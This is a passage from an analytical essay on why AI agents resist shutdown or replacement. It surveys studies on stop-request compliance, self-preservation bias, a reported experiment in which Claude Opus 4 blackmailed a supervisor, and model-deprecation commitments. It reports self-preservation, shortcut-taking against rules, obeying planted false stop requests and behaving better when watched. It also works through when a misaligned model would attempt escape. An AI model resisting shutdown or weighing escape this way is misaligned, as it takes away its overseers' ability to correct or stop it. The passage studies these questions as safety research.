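The unfinished-work explanation is also less reassuring than it sounds. A model that resists shutdown to solve ten maths problems is treating survival as an instrumental goal. It stops resisting once it has solved them because the task is a one-off goal. If the same model had an accumulating goal, such as supplying a town with water for as long as possible, its work would never be finished and it would always have this reason to resist.

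Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether doubt about who sent a stop request also affects compliance. They inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and gave the models a way to check that a request came from the real operator. In 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Without the means to check, its rate on that set was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%.

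A model is sometimes right to be suspicious of a stop request. The researchers also hid false stop requests in data that the models had to read, and again gave them no way to check whether the requests were genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed a genuine request, obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones.

Doubt doesn't explain all the failures to comply, though. In the tests built from real developers' conversations, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The reasons models gave for carrying on were mostly that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished.

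Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply in at most 1.1% of Biyani and colleagues' tests on any set of tasks, but it showed self-preservation in 64% of Zhang and colleagues' runs. A fixed drive to survive is unlikely to produce both figures. The difference may be that Biyani and colleagues' models received a direct order, while Zhang and colleagues' agents had to make a decision and often had reason to think nobody would check it.

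*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) further supports the view that the task matters most. The study tested ten models on seven routine computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate rose from about 2% to 18% when the official procedure could not finish the job. Adding a threat to the agent's existence lowered the rate by only half a percentage point. In most of the jobs, however, the shortcut would have completed the work but would not have kept the agent running, so the threat gave even an agent that badly wanted to survive little reason to take it.

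### Signs of concern for continuation

Some models resist replacement even when they have no work to finish. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of a current system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement. The models sometimes favoured whichever system they were playing. Thirteen did so in more than 40% of the scenarios, and the rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4.

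Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system lowered the rate by 9 percentage points in one Qwen model and by 17 in a version of it trained to reason. We would expect this from Hao and Ho's finding that models protect whatever they have learned to call "I".

These models may have argued for the side they were given. They also only gave advice and took no action. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was willing to give way even to models with worse scores.

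Role-play is a less convincing explanation of an experiment at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it often blackmailed the supervisor. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. If the model had merely been acting out a story, recognising the story as fiction should not have reduced the blackmail so much. However, it may have behaved better in those runs because it thought it was being watched.

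Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models also acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing about protecting loved ones and strangers, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Neither explanation depends on how long the agent expects to last, so an agent that behaves this way might resist a shutdown without meeting the second condition for survival-first deferral.

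### How long models last

*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that whether an agent resists shutdown also depends on what it regards as shutdown. A coding session may last an hour, while the model stays in service for a year or two and its weights may survive much longer.

By the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 stayed in service for 12 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14, compared with about 22 months for the older Claude Opus 3. For most of its current models, Anthropic says only that it will retire them no sooner than a year after release. It gives customers at least 60 days' notice.

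Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. One reason for these commitments was safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

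Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Models with published weights need no such promise, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer can no longer delete every copy.

A model can also remain available after retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do the same for other models. In its interview, Claude Opus 3 said that it was "at peace" with its retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias such answers.

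### Whether stored weights weaken the incentive

Suppose a model expects to do 100 units of work if it stays in service and none if its developer deletes it. If it cares only about that work, it would give up as much as 100 units to avoid deletion. Now suppose the developer would store the weights instead, with a 30% chance that someone later runs the model and lets it do the same amount of work. It would then do 30 units on average after retirement, so it would give up at most 70 to stay in service.

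If nobody will ever run the model again, storing its weights makes no difference to an agent that cares only about finishing its task, because stored weights do no work. Storage could still reassure an agent that wants its weights to exist for their own sake. An agent worried about an unfinished job needs something else, such as a reliable fallback for the work. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a reliable fallback reduced the resistance that agents justified by citing the task, but a milder fate for the agent did not.

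Storage might also make an agent more patient, and a patient agent has reason to give up more to control whether it shuts down. If it expects someone to run it again, it may accept retirement but give up a lot to stop anyone from deleting its last copy or retraining it in a way that changes its goal. Nobody appears to have tested whether telling a model about Anthropic's promise changes what it does.

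### Whether early replacement makes an agent hurry

A model that will certainly be retired in a year gains nothing from starting a bunker that takes ten years to build. If it can't change the date, it should work on what it can finish before then. Putting survival first makes sense only for a model that thinks it can postpone its retirement.

One response in Biyani and colleagues' tests is a small example of this kind of hurry. A message told the model Kimi K3 that it had used 95% of its computing budget and must stop at once. It replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." The model disobeyed the order, but it sped up its work rather than putting it off.

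Hurry could be dangerous in a model whose goal its developers would reject. Suppose such a model has a 2% chance of escaping their control if it tries today and a 10% chance if it waits a year. Waiting improves its odds only if it has more than a 20% chance of still being in service, with the same goal, a year later. Frequent replacement therefore encourages such a model to act while it is still likely to fail. Its developers may be better off with that than with a model that waits for a good opportunity, though a failed attempt could still do harm.

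Whether a model accepts replacement depends largely on what it expects of its successor. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival especially when the new model would not share its values. When Migliarini and colleagues gave models real test scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. A model that expects its successor to pursue the same goal loses little by retiring, so it has less reason to resist replacement or rush its work.
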